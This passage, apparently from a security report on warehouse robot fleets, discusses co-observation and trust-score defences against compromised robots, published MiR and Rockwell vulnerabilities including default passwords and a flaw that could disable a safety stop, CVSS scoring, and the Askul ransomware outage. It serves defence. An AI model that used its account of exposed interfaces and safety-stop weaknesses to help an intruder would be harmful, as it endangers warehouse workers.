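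For the stealthy attacker, the check could confirm that a release was safe in about 98% of cases with one step released and about 90% with longer releases. This share fell to about 70% with only 10 robots, but never dropped below 95% with more than 70. The theorem's guarantee is therefore not always available, even for a single step. Some of the failures may occur because the check is cautious, but Wardega and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised robot close to the forbidden cell and far from all the others can be certain of success.

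An attack is more likely to succeed when the gaps between sightings are longer. Robots that others saw at least every 10 steps passed the check in every case. The bold attacker reached the forbidden cell in fewer than 10% of simulations when the longest gap was under 15 steps, and in about 70% when it was 40 steps. An operator could calculate these gaps from ordinary traffic records and put a camera where they are longest. The model already allows for fixed cameras as observers.

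The check took 48 seconds on average for 10 robots and just over 2 minutes for 100, on one processor core. Runs took up to 6 minutes, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 2 minutes. Because the software can check each robot separately, the researchers estimate that eight cores would cut the longest run to 45 seconds. That may still be slow for a warehouse where new orders keep changing the plan. A robot that crosses one cell per second would finish the average 49-step plan in less than a minute.

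Wardega and colleagues did not measure how much the shorter releases delay deliveries. A robot that has been sent only its next step has to stop as soon as the Wi-Fi fails, whereas one with 20 steps can keep driving. The operator would have to weigh the risk of a rare attack against delays that might happen every day.

### Attackers who cooperate, and sightings that fail

Several robots may be compromised in this model, but each attacker acts alone and does not know about the others. Wardega and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the operator monitors the robots' communications. But warehouse robots often run the same software, so one flaw could give one person control of many of them. If B were also compromised in the example, it could falsely report seeing A, and only C would expose the lie, or no one would if C were compromised too.

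The model also assumes that every robot sees its neighbours perfectly and on time, but real sightings sometimes fail by accident. A flat lidar can detect a robot without identifying it, so the robots would probably need markers or a short-range radio signal. In the demonstration fleet described above, a robot whose bumper touches something pauses for 5 seconds, which would be long enough to miss a sighting. If each of 100 robots had to report one sighting a minute, and one sighting in 1,000 failed by accident, the fleet manager would raise about six false alarms an hour. Waiting for a second missed sighting before raising an alarm would remove most of these, but it would delay the detection of A until step 3, after A has left the forbidden cell.

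Some of these alarms would be useful even without an attacker. A robot that has lost its position because of a falsified laser scan or a worn wheel also turns up in the wrong place and reports the wrong position, even though it has not been compromised. Co-observation cannot distinguish it from a compromised robot, but in both cases someone should stop and inspect the robot.

Real AMRs do not move from cell to cell, either. Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, extend co-observation to free movement. Between two sightings at q₁ and q₂, at times t₁ and t₂, a robot with top speed v can reach only the points q for which

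d(q₁, q) + d(q, q₂) ≤ v · (t₂ − t₁)

where d is distance. These points fill an ellipse. If no forbidden area overlaps it, the robot cannot enter one and still be on time for the next sighting. Take an AMR with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and two sightings 12 metres apart. If they are 10 seconds apart, the robot can stray up to 4.5 metres to the side. If they are 20 seconds apart, it can stray almost 14 metres, unless racks are in the way.

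This guarantee is stronger than the one on the grid, because it holds even if the attacker is bold and knows the whole plan. But a plan that meets it may not exist. Yang and Tron tried the method with three robots mapping a 10-by-10-metre area, in simulation and on a laboratory testbed. They found no secure plan until they added a fixed checkpoint, such as a security camera, and the secure routes then left one corner unexplored. In simulation, they solved both problems by adding robots that travel between the routes to provide sightings, but three routes needed three extra robots. For most warehouses, a camera would surely be cheaper than doubling the fleet. The method also covers only one compromised robot at a time.

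### Could false sightings discredit honest robots?

A compromised robot can also leave an honest robot out of its report, or claim to have seen it in a forbidden area. The fleet manager then cannot tell which robot is lying. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that work without a central planner, and it allows for attackers that coordinate.

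If honest robots never make false accusations, then whenever one robot accuses another, at least one of the two is compromised. Each robot collects all the accusations, picks out as many accuser-accused pairs as it can without using any robot twice, and ignores the reports of both robots in each pair. Since every pair contains at least one compromised robot, this method never ignores more honest robots than compromised ones.

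In the three-robot example, B and C both accuse A. Only one pair is possible, because both accusations involve A, so the method blocks A and one of the two honest robots. Robot A gains nothing by accusing B and C, or even 50 other robots, because it can still be in only one pair. An honest robot on the blocklist can keep working, because the others ignore only its reports.

The method blocks every compromised robot only if each group of compromised robots is linked by accusations to at least as many different honest robots as it has members. If B is the only honest robot that accuses either of two compromised robots, B can be paired with only one of them, and the other remains unblocked.

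In a simulation with 200 honest and 100 compromised robots, the honest robots blocked every attacker within a few hundred time steps. By the method's arithmetic, 100 of the 200 honest robots must also have been on the blocklist by then. The task was to follow a moving target, and none of the tests involved a warehouse.

The weakest assumption is that honest robots never make false accusations. A dirty sensor or a badly parked pallet could cause one, and the researchers leave such cases to later work. A fleet manager could run the same calculation centrally, but it should treat the result as a reason to check the robots involved. Footage from a camera that neither robot controls could show which one is telling the truth, and the honest one could then be removed from the blocklist.

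### Checking the robot's hardware and the timing of its messages

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* ranks multi-robot defences among the least developed. It calls for device identity, authenticated messages and protection against lying robots. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to provide the first two.

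In hardware attestation, a security chip proves a robot's identity at start-up with a key that only that chip holds. The chip also provides fingerprints of the robot's software, which the system can compare with approved values. A robot that fails the check cannot join the fleet. The check added 314 milliseconds to start-up, which hardly matters for a robot that works a full shift. Gonzales and colleagues do not report any trial in which a robot with altered software failed the check.

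Their second measure detects someone who intercepts and changes commands on the way to the robot. The controller adds small random variations to the times at which it sends commands. The robot then calculates the kurtosis of the intervals between them, which measures how often extreme values occur:

K = (mean of (Δ − Δ̄)⁴) / (mean of (Δ − Δ̄)²)²

Δ is the time between two commands and Δ̄ is its average. K is about 3 when the variations follow a normal distribution. A device that intercepts, changes and forwards commands disturbs their timing, so the robot raises an alarm if K falls below 2 or rises above 4.5.

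In a laboratory test on one TurtleBot3, the method detected all 20 attacks and raised a false alarm in one of 20 runs without an attack. Each decision uses 5 seconds of commands. At that error rate, a robot operating normally would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds, but 20 runs are too few to establish the rate.

Neither measure would reliably expose robot A. The timing check protects commands from an outsider on the network, but A receives its commands intact and then disobeys them. Attestation could catch an attacker who replaced A's software before it started. It would miss one who took control while the software was running, and it cannot verify a position report. It helps co-observation mainly by making it harder to add invented robots that vouch for a liar. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* depends on keeping such robots out, as it assumes that a trusted authority has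 given every robot an identity that no one can forge.

### Judging robots by the jobs they finish

A robot can also lie about its position to attract work. If it claims to be next to a shelf, the fleet manager gives it the job, and the order waits while the robot does nothing. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that gives each robot two trust scores. The attackers in its model coordinate, and may limit the distance between their false and true positions to avoid detection.

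The location score compares the reported position with an independent reference and averages the result over time. The behaviour score depends on the robot's work:

trust = α / (α + β)

Both α and β start at 1. Each completed pickup adds 0.25 to α, and each expired request or missed pickup adds 0.25 to β. The system permanently removes a robot if either score provides strong enough evidence against it, and keeps using the robot if the evidence is inconclusive.

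The behaviour score changes so slowly that a robot that never completes a pickup must collect at least 32 penalties before its trust reaches the removal threshold of 0.1. The location score is averaged over 67 one-minute steps. These settings protect honest robots from removal after a few unlucky jobs, but they would be far too slow to stop a robot that needs only one visit to a forbidden area. Co-observation is better suited to that attack because it can react to a single missed sighting.

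Francos and colleagues simulated two days of pickups and deliveries on a map of central San Francisco, using real taxi demand. Without the defence, one lying robot made the backlog and cancellations keep growing in a fleet with 35 honest robots. This result depends partly on fleet size, since 35 robots was about the minimum that could handle the demand. Using the two scores together left the fewest attackers in service and wrongly removed few honest robots. The behaviour score alone removed no honest robots in that comparison, but took longer to find the attackers.

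Removing the lying robots did not always undo the damage. One of the planners chose each assignment by simulating future jobs, and before the attackers were detected, its simulations included work they would never do. When it simulated only 10 minutes ahead, cancellations could keep rising even after the system had removed the attackers. Simulating further ahead helped, as did spare capacity. With 49 honest robots, one attacker and simulations reaching 30 minutes ahead, this planner did better than a simpler one that only matched robots to current requests.

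A warehouse has one advantage over a taxi service, because a worker or a barcode scanner at the packing station can confirm, independently of the robot, that a shelf has arrived. The location score is harder to reproduce because the simulation used each robot's true position as the reference. A real site would need to get that reference from cameras, floor codes read by a separate device, or co-observations from other robots.

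Radio signals might also help robots judge whether to trust one another. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes how robots can get evidence about one another from the physical properties of their communications, regardless of what the messages contain. These measurements are uncertain, so robots need to collect many or pool them. Harvard University's *Resilience in Multi-Robot Coordination* describes a method in which robots also use the opinions of trusted neighbours, so the time needed to judge the whole team does not grow with its size.

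Francos and colleagues did not test a compromised robot that behaves normally on most jobs. Such a robot could keep a good behaviour score and still fail to deliver the few loads the attacker is targeting. An operator could look for this pattern by comparing failed deliveries by customer, product and destination as well as by robot.

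## Security flaws found in robots and fleet software on the market

In most of the laboratory attacks on robot data, the attacker is already on the robot's network or has malicious software running on the robot. Flaws in commercial products could have provided that access. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new database of flaws in all kinds of robots, most of which an attacker could exploit without touching the robot. The best-documented flaws in warehouse robots are in those made by Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish manufacturer whose AMRs work in warehouses, factories and hospitals. None of the advisories for the MiR and Rockwell flaws below reports an attack on a working warehouse.

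### Robots that obeyed anyone on their network

*Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, a 2021 warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists ten flaws in five robot models and in MiR's fleet manager. The most serious for control of the robot involved two interfaces to the Robot Operating System (ROS) that accepted commands without a login. An intruder who reached these interfaces could drive the robot, stop it or copy its data.

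To reach them, an attacker had to connect to the robot itself, by cable or through a Wi-Fi access point the robot broadcast for initial setup. According to MiR's *PSA-002* (2021), robots shipped before June 2020 all had default passwords for this access point. Someone within Wi-Fi range who knew the password could connect unless the operator had changed it or switched the access point off after setup, as the manual required.

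MiR secured the two interfaces in stages. According to MiR's *PSA-004* (2021), software version 2.10.2.1, the first that CISA does not list as affected, put one interface behind a firewall. The other did not require a login on robots until version 3, so an operator who stopped at 2.10.2.1 may have believed the problem was solved while one interface was still open. The advisory is also inconsistent about the customer's own Wi-Fi. According to its overview, the interfaces are not exposed to that network, but according to its recommendations, an attacker there could still reach one of them. It is safer for operators to assume that the recommendations are correct.

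Other flaws on CISA's list let an intruder do less or required more access. One let someone with physical access boot the robot from a USB drive and alter its stored data. Another let an intruder block the web dashboard, which might leave the robots driving normally while their supervisor could no longer see or direct them.

### The flaw that reached the safety functions

One of the ten flaws could have disabled a safety stop. In MiR's robots, a safety controller, a small separate computer made by SICK, triggers this stop. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) acknowledges that robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords for this controller too, and that an attacker on the robot's internal network could use them to disable the emergency stop function. MITRE's *RVD#2558*, the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of known flaws, identifies the affected stop as the one triggered when an object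 comes too close, which is the protection the safety-rated scanner provides.

MiR considers this flaw especially critical in combination with the default Wi-Fi password, because the Wi-Fi gave access to the internal network. If both default passwords were unchanged, a stranger could have used them to reach the system that keeps a robot from hitting people. Even a safety stop that works independently of route planning can be reachable through the same network.

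Disabling the protective stop would not by itself make the robot hit anyone. The robot would presumably keep steering around people until its planning failed or the attacker also took over the steering. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that navigation would keep working, which makes the change hard to detect before something happens. A site should therefore test the protective stop with an object regularly, and again after any suspected intrusion.

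Software updates do not fix this flaw. Robots shipped since June 2020 have a unique controller password, but on older robots somebody has to change the password by hand, so a robot bought in 2019 could be running the latest software with its original password.

### The flaws with 2025 numbers

The defence company Lockheed Martin has a red team, a group that attacks systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses. The team found several flaws in MiR's software, two of which are particularly relevant to the laboratory attacks.

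MiR's *MSA-16* (2024) describes CVE-2025-8748, which allowed a logged-in user to run any command on the computer running the robot's or the fleet manager's software. Szvoren and colleagues assume this kind of access to a robot when they place a false obstacle in its cost map. An attacker with this access to the fleet manager could affect every robot on the site.

MiR's *MSA-13* (2024) covers CVE-2025-8749, a flaw that allowed a logged-in user to copy files from a robot. MiR's robots store floor maps and missions. If the flaw exposed those files, an attacker could have obtained the map and the journey that Szvoren and colleagues assume their attacker already has, although copying files does not itself delay or move anything.

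Both flaws require a valid login, but MiR warns in *PSA-003* (2021) that all its robots and fleet managers ship with predefined web accounts that have default passwords. Anyone on the network who knew these passwords could log in if the site had never changed them. CISA's assessments, reproduced by GCVE (2025) and *CVE-2025-8748* (2025), record no exploitation of either flaw.

These flaws are older than their 2025 CVE numbers suggest. MiR first published both advisories in March 2024, but the CVE entries didn't appear until August 2025. MiR fixed both flaws in version 3.0.0, and it was already describing version 3's security changes in August 2022. An operator who relied on CVE alerts would have learned of the flaws almost 17 months after MiR announced them, and perhaps three years after a fixed version existed.

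MiR has since published *CVE-2025-13819* (2025), which describes a flaw, fixed in version 3.7.0, that let an attacker create links that appeared to lead to the robot's web page but led to the attacker's site. The attacker needed no login, but somebody had to click the link. A worker who then typed in a password would have given the attacker the login needed to exploit CVE-2025-8748 on older software.

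### What a severity score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw whose effects stay within the affected component is

6.42 · [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 · V · K · P · U

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that the attacker can read data, change it or make the system unusable. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four factors describe how easy the attack is: how close the attacker has to be (V), how complex the attack is (K), what login it requires (P) and whether a user has to do something first (U).

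CVE-2025-8748 has a CVSS severity score of 8.8. Its high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability contributes 5.87, and its exploitability over the network with an ordinary login contributes 2.84. The total of 8.71 is rounded up to 8.8. If no login were needed, the score would be 9.8. CVE-2025-8749 is just as easy to exploit but only exposes data, so its impact contributes 3.60 and its score is 6.5.

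The formula for the CVSS base score has no term for injury. CISA gives 8.8 both to the flaw that disables the safety stop and to one that gives an attacker control of a robot whose stop still works. The robot's weight does not affect the score either. At 1.2 metres per second, a 200-kilogram robot has 144 joules of kinetic energy and a 1,500-kilogram robot has 1,080, but the same flaw gets the same score on both. CVSS version 4.0 added an optional safety rating, which does not change the base score.

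Scores also depend on what access the scorer assumes the attacker has. MiR scores the safety controller flaw 9.8, while CISA scores it 8.8 because it assumes the attacker must be on an adjacent network. The score is 9.8 if the attacker can come from any connected network. INCIBE lists the flaw at 9.8 under version 3 of the scoring system and 7.5 under version 2.

MiR adds a rating of the risk to customers, which can differ sharply from the score. *PSA-005* gives unencrypted data on the robot's disk a score of 7.5 but a customer risk of "Low", because only MiR's support staff have accounts on the robot's operating system. MiR rates the customer risk from the safety controller flaw "Critical". The customer risk rating is more useful to a warehouse than the score, although a supplier has an interest in keeping it low. An operator could sort flaws first by what they could make a robot do, then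 use the second part of the score to judge how easily someone could exploit them.

### A weakness in stored passwords

Rockwell Automation, a US supplier, sells OTTO AMRs and the fleet software that manages their work, charging, parking and traffic. Rockwell Automation's *OTTO® Fleet Manager* (2026), published in August, describes CVE-2026-75112, a flaw scored 6.8 under CVSS 3.1 that the company found in routine testing. The company has corrected the flaw and knows of no exploitation.

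The fleet manager stores passwords as hashes, scrambled values that an attacker cannot simply reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, scramble each guess and compare the result with the stolen hashes. A setting called the work factor deliberately slows each guess. In bcrypt, the method Rockwell uses, raising the work factor by one doubles the work per guess, so a setting four steps too low makes guessing 16 times faster. Rockwell does not publish the setting it used.

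To exploit the weakness, an intruder would have to obtain an unencrypted backup of the system, guess a password from it, and then reach the fleet manager to log in. This is much harder than it was to exploit MiR's open interfaces, but a successful intruder could have much wider influence, because the account might control the whole fleet.

Version 2.36.3 fixes the flaw and lets operators encrypt backups with a passphrase, but it still supports unencrypted ones. Updating does not protect backups that someone has already copied, so it would be sensible to change the passwords afterwards and to delete old backups or restrict access to them.

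The outcomes in the last column are inferences from the advisories, since none of them reports a test in a warehouse.

| Flaw | What an intruder needed first | What it would have allowed | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR, open control interfaces | A connection to the robot by cable or its own Wi-Fi | Control of the robot | Delay, misdirection, stoppage |
| MiR, safety controller | Access to the robot's internal network and an unchanged default password | Disabling the safety stop | Collision, if steering also fails or the attacker controls it |
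| MiR, CVE-2025-8748 | Network access and a valid login | Any command on a robot or the fleet manager | Delay, misdirection, stoppage |
| MiR, CVE-2025-8749 | Network access and a valid login | Copying files from a robot | None directly, but helps in planning an attack |
| OTTO, CVE-2026-75112 | A stolen unencrypted backup | Easier guessing of passwords | None until the intruder logs in, then possibly delay, misdirection or stoppage across the fleet |

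### Do more advisories mean worse robots?

The number of advisories for a supplier's robots depends on how many flaws they have, how hard people look for them and how much the supplier publishes. MiR's advisories therefore don't by themselves show that its robots are less secure than those of a supplier that has published none. If one supplier has 40 flaws and publishes four, while another has 10 and publishes eight, the second has twice as many advisories but a quarter of the flaws.

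MiR's record supports this objection. MiR's *Security Advisories* (2025) lists 18 advisories: eleven from May 2021, one from December 2021, five from March 2024 and one from December 2025. In one, MiR only informs customers that a widely publicised flaw in other software does not affect it. The two large batches followed work by outside researchers. MiR published nothing in 2022 or 2023, although its software probably already contained the flaws it announced in 2024. A simple count would also make Rockwell look worse for testing its own product and publishing the result.

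A control interface without a login and a shared password on a safety controller were still poor design choices, whoever found them. The security company Alias Robotics reported flaws to MiR on 4 May 2020 and published 14 of them on 24 June, after about 50 days instead of its usual 90. In *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, Alias Robotics accuses MiR of knowing about several critical flaws for more than six months without acting, and of asking for a ten-year confidentiality agreement. This is one side of a dispute, and Alias Robotics sells software to protect these robots. MiR did begin shipping robots with unique passwords in June 2020, but it did not publish its own advisories until May 2021.

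MiR now invites reports of security flaws under its *Product Security* policy, in force since 26 August 2026. The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules, and immediately escalates any report that involves a safety function or unauthorised movement. The rules forbid researchers to bypass the safety scanners and emergency stop, or even to measure how they respond. This ban is understandable because a careless test could injure someone, but it also means that outsiders who obey the rules will not look for another flaw like the one in the safety controller. A lack of such reports would therefore be weak evidence that no such flaws exist. A buyer could ask for the results of the supplier's own security tests on the scanners and emergency stop.

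### Separate networks and unique passwords

Network separation divides a site's network into segments, with a firewall that passes only approved traffic between them. On an undivided network of 200 devices, each robot may be reachable from the other 199. If the robots have their own segment and the firewall admits only traffic from the fleet manager, an intruder on an office laptop has to compromise the fleet manager or the firewall before reaching a robot. CISA recommends keeping control systems off the internet and separate from the business network, and warns that a VPN for remote access is only as secure as the devices connected to it.

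Other warehouse equipment needs the same attention. In *Barcode scanners in cybersecurity threat to warehouse industry*, Gibson (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found a new way to attack a warehouse through a widely used scanner model. In *Hacking warehouses by all means necessary*, Laskov (2026) describes research on attacks through scanners, label printers and robots, and says an attack on the WMS can block the whole operation. An intruder could bypass the firewall through scanners and printers that share a network segment with the robots.

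A robot that broadcasts its own Wi-Fi creates a similar gap, because anyone who joins that network is already behind the firewall. MiR's *Evaluate cybersecurity* tells operators to switch off these access points on older robots after setup. It also recommends port locks on the robots, since network separation does not stop someone who can plug in a cable.

Unique passwords limit the damage from a single leak. If 50 robots share a password, one careless contractor can expose all of them. Separate accounts for each worker also let a manager cancel one person's access without affecting the others, and make the logs more useful after an incident.

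### Why updates reach robots late

Many warehouse robots work around the clock, so they can't restart overnight for updates as an office computer can. Alias Robotics says robots are very rarely updated, because updates affect production and involve complex installations, and that a robot's working life is more than ten years. In 2020 it also complained that customers had to pay for MiR's updates and that distributors and integrators were responsible for installing them. MiR, however, says in *AMR 및 사이버 보안*, a Korean-language page on AMR security, that customers can install updates over the air with minimal disruption.

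Installing the update may well be manageable. Suppose a site has 60 robots and each needs 40 minutes for the update and a test drive. If staff update three at a time, the job takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, with only 5% of the fleet out of service at a time. A faulty update is probably a bigger concern for the operator, because it could change how the robots dock or exchange data with the WMS and cause the same problem on all 60. Trying the update on two robots first reduces that risk but leaves the other 58 unpatched for longer.

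Larger updates, such as moving MiR's robots from version 2 to version 3, are harder. That move has its own migration guide, and a site may have to change the fleet manager and the robots together. Few managers would want to do that just before the busiest season. MiR also needs time to validate each fix before release because its robots are safety-related vehicles. An operator who has to wait can still tighten firewall rules and change passwords the same day, as MiR advises for the flaws Lockheed Martin found.

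The operator may also depend on the supplier to find out whether a robot is affected by a flaw. In October 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, rates their severity at 9.2 and says they let an attacker run code remotely without logging in, although the extent of successful attacks was unclear. PHP also runs the web pages built into many devices, and Knake (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that their owners cannot patch it themselves. Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB have confirmed that some of their products are affected, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*. An undated notice on MiR's *Security Advisories* page announces an investigation but gives no result. Until MiR publishes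 one, its customers would be wise to restrict access to the robots' web pages to the few computers that need it.

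## Cyberattacks that disrupted automated warehouses

Attackers have stopped automated warehouses by disabling the software that assigns the machines their jobs, without needing a flaw in the robots. The best-documented case is an October 2025 ransomware attack on Askul, a Japanese online retailer of office and household goods. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand payment for the key. Askul (2026) describes ten highly automated distribution sites, all run by its own group, and reports that shipping stopped for about two months.

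### How the attackers got in

The attackers logged in through an administrator account that Askul had given a contractor and exempted from multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The password had leaked, but it is unclear how. Trend Micro quotes these findings from Askul's own investigation in *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025). Trend Micro sells security products, so it has an interest in the lessons companies draw from such cases.

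The intruders entered Askul's systems on 5 June and released the ransomware on 19 October, 136 days later. In the ransomware cases Trend Micro handled between 2019 and 2024, the average gap was about seven days. A long stay gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder, but Askul did not monitor its systems around the clock. Trend Micro thinks the intruders spent the time searching for sensitive data. About 740,000 sets of data on customers and employees leaked as a result of the attack, according to Jiji Press' *Askul Suffers 740,000 Sets of Data Breached after Cyberattack* (2025).

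The ransomware encrypted several systems that ran the distribution centres, along with backups in the same data centre. These systems included the warehouse management system (WMS), according to Briefly's *E-tailer resumes sales 45 days after ransomware attack*. The next day, Askul announced in *ランサムウェア感染によるシステム障害発生について* (2025) that it had stopped taking and shipping orders at all three of its online shops. It also cancelled existing shipments, according to The Record's *Japanese retailer Askul halts online orders, shipments after ransomware attack*.

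### Did the machines stop?

According to SecurityWeek, Askul said that its highly automated logistics systems had also shut down. It is unclear from this statement which machines stopped, or whether any were AMRs.

Askul's half-year report, *半期報告書* (2026), records 682 million yen of depreciation on equipment and software that stood idle because of the damage to its logistics systems. The half-year ended on 20 November, so it included at most 33 days of the outage. If the group's depreciation builds up evenly, it would total about 1.1 billion yen over 33 days, and the idle assets would account for roughly 60% of that. This is only a rough inference, but it suggests that much of the automation stood idle, not just a few servers.

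The attackers did not have to reach the machines to stop them. Without the WMS, the fleet manager receives no new requests, and a robot with a perfect map and working sensors has nowhere to go. The fleet can finish only the jobs it already has, which takes about

t = Q · s / n

minutes, where Q is the number of waiting jobs, s the minutes each job takes and n the number of robots. In a made-up fleet of 60 robots with 400 three-minute jobs waiting, work would run out after 20 minutes. A longer queue would help little, because the packing stations also need order details and address labels.

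Askul may have extended the stoppage on purpose by cutting the connections between its data centres and logistics sites, a step reported in Teiss' *Askul confirms theft of 740,000 customer records in October ransomware attack*. Cutting such links can stop an infection from spreading to the machines, but it also leaves working machines without instructions.

### Two months of recovery

Askul's services returned in stages. The dates below come from Trend Micro, Briefly and Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025).

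| Date in 2025 | Days after the attack | What Askul could do again |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | 10 | Ship some products on a trial basis |
| Early November | About two weeks | Take orders by fax |
| 3 December | 45 | Take online orders from business customers, with the WMS repaired |
| 17 December | 59 | Ship through the logistics system at two centres, with eight more to follow |

The automation came back two weeks after the warehouse management system (WMS). These accounts do not explain the delay, but staff probably had to test the connections to the equipment and correct stock records that no longer matched the shelves.

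In the meantime, workers shipped goods by hand. Customers could order only 500 single-item products at first, but about 16,000 were available by 15 December, according to FilingReader's *Askul services rebound after ransomware attack* (2025), a machine-written summary of company information. Askul acknowledges in its half-year report that manual shipping did not make up for the loss of normal sales.

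According to the same report, Askul's main business, which serves companies, sold 27.6 billion yen less than in the same half of the previous year, when it averaged 0.97 billion yen a day. At that rate, 33 days of sales would have come to 32 billion yen. If sales before the attack matched the previous year's, the business lost roughly 86% of its normal sales during those 33 days. Manual shipping and anything else that still worked therefore brought in only about one-seventh of normal sales.

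### What the attack cost

By 20 November, Askul had recorded 5.2 billion yen in response costs. These included the costs of keeping the logistics sites ready to restart, investigating and restoring systems, and writing down goods that had passed their shipping deadline. In January 2026, it arranged a 50-billion-yen credit line in case it ran short of cash.

Lost sales were a much larger problem. Askul reported sales of 400.2 billion yen for the year to May 2026 in its annual report, *有価証券報告書* (2026), down 17% from 481.1 billion. At the half-year gross margin of 24%, the lost sales would have brought in about 19 billion yen of gross profit, before delivery costs.

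The company went from a net profit of 9.1 billion yen to a net loss of 22.2 billion. Notes in the annual report attribute the loss to the attack, but the report also lists a write-down connected with a subsidiary and the company's largest sales promotion ever. The promotion was meant to restore sales after the attack, so it seems fair to count it as a cost of the attack. The write-down may have had other causes, so the full loss probably overstates the damage.

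Some customers may not have come back. *ASKUL (2678) investor relations material* (Quartr, 2026) reports that sales in the first quarter of the following financial year were still 8.2% lower than a year earlier, though it also cites difficult market conditions. An operator that budgets only for system repairs would miss most of the loss.

### When a supplier's systems fail

Askul also ships goods for other companies. Trend Micro notes that Muji's operator and the department store company Sogo & Seibu reported disruption, although the attackers had not broken into either company's systems.

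An attack on a software supplier can also disrupt the warehouses that depend on it. In November 2024, an attack on Blue Yonder, a US supplier of supply-chain software, disrupted the warehouse management systems that the British grocer Morrisons used for fresh food and produce. Morrisons said it had switched to a backup process. The hardware cooperative Ace Hardware was attacked directly in October 2023, which disrupted its warehouse management systems. *Касперский пришёл на склад за единорогом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a July 2026 attack on Alliance Distribution Services disrupted book deliveries in Australia.

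Askul controlled its own repair, so it could rebuild its systems and decide which sites to reopen first, but a company that rents its warehouse management system may have to wait while the supplier helps other customers. Such a company would be wise to agree on a maximum recovery time in the contract and to keep its own copy of the stock records, so that workers can at least find the goods.

### What Kaspersky tested

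In October 2026, Kaspersky published the results of a warehouse security audit. Kaspersky sells security products and services, so it benefits if warehouses take the risk seriously. Its researchers followed a fictional order from delivery to dispatch, combining equipment tests with hypothetical attacks. Antipov distinguishes what they tested from what they only modelled.

| Target | Access needed | Possible effect | Evidence |
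|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode scanner | Bluetooth range, no login | Keystrokes on the connected computer | Test bench |
| Mobile label printer | Incorrect Bluetooth pairing settings | Running a program on a device connected to the warehouse Wi-Fi | Security assessment of one model |
| Oracle's WMS | A login with few rights | Changing or deleting critical data | Oracle has confirmed the flaw |
| Delivery notes and shipments | Not tested | Sending goods to the wrong place | Scenario only |

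An attacker can reach the computer through the scanner because the scanner's base station acts as a keyboard. Gibson explains that the base station and the scanners do not authenticate each other, so an attacker within range can send keystrokes that the computer accepts as a worker's. Kaspersky observed this pattern in devices from several manufacturers. One flaw, in Honeywell scanners, has a severity score of 8.1, and Honeywell recommends updating the firmware. Antipov notes that wireless signals can reach the car park, so the attacker may not have to enter the building.

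The bench test went only as far as the computer. An attacker would still have to get from there to the WMS, and a separate network segment or an account with limited rights could prevent that. Kaspersky considers that step possible, but neither Gibson nor Antipov describes a test of the whole route in a working warehouse.

An attacker who reached the WMS could misdirect robots without deceiving any sensors. Antipov points out that an altered record carries an error into later stages even when the equipment works correctly. If the WMS lists a kettle on the wrong shelf, a robot will follow a valid route to that shelf. Comparing the robot's map with its laser scans would not reveal the error, because both are correct. A worker who scans the item at the packing station would probably notice the mismatch, unless the attacker had also changed the order.

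### Why ransom is the better explanation

The attack on Askul appears to have been extortion. The criminal group RansomHouse claimed responsibility and said it had taken more than a terabyte of data, according to SecurityWeek. The group published data on 10 November and 2 December. Askul says it neither contacted the attackers nor paid them.

Extortion works best when the victim notices the damage immediately and loses money every day. If only the length of the outage mattered, paying would save the victim money when

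R < c · (T₀ − T₁)

where R is the ransom, c the loss per day, T₀ the number of days to recover without the attackers' key, and T₁ the number with it. Suppose a warehouse loses €200,000 a day and needs 45 days to recover without the key but 15 with it. Any ransom below €6 million would then be cheaper than the longer outage. With good backups, the warehouse could also recover in 15 days on its own, and the key would be worth nothing.

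This explains why attackers target backups. Teiss reports that they deliberately deleted Askul's. The formula omits the risk that the decryption key does not work and the threat to publish stolen data, which backups do not protect against.

An extortionist who secretly sent robots down the wrong aisle would have little to demand payment for. The intruders had access to Askul's systems for more than four months, and published accounts do not report that they altered robots' routes. Thieves might want to misdirect a particular load, but they would need to know what it was and have someone waiting to collect it.

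Some attackers want to disrupt physical equipment. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) cites Canadian authorities on three attacks by hacktivists, who attack computer systems for political reasons. The attackers changed the pressure in a town's water supply, set off false alarms at an oil and gas company, and set the wrong temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo. A similar group could target a warehouse and consider the attack a success even without a ransom.

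None of the incidents described here is a confirmed attack on a warehouse robot's navigation, but such attacks could have happened without being detected. Ransomware victims usually find a demand for money, whereas a slight delay to a robot looks like the result of ordinary traffic. Public reports would therefore consist mostly of ransomware cases even if subtle interference were fairly common.

### Backups that an intruder cannot reach

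Before the attack, Askul had duplicated its core systems and backed up data in real time, according to its half-year report. These measures help when a disk or server fails. But a real-time backup can also copy the encrypted files, and an intruder with an administrator account may be able to delete any copy on the same network.

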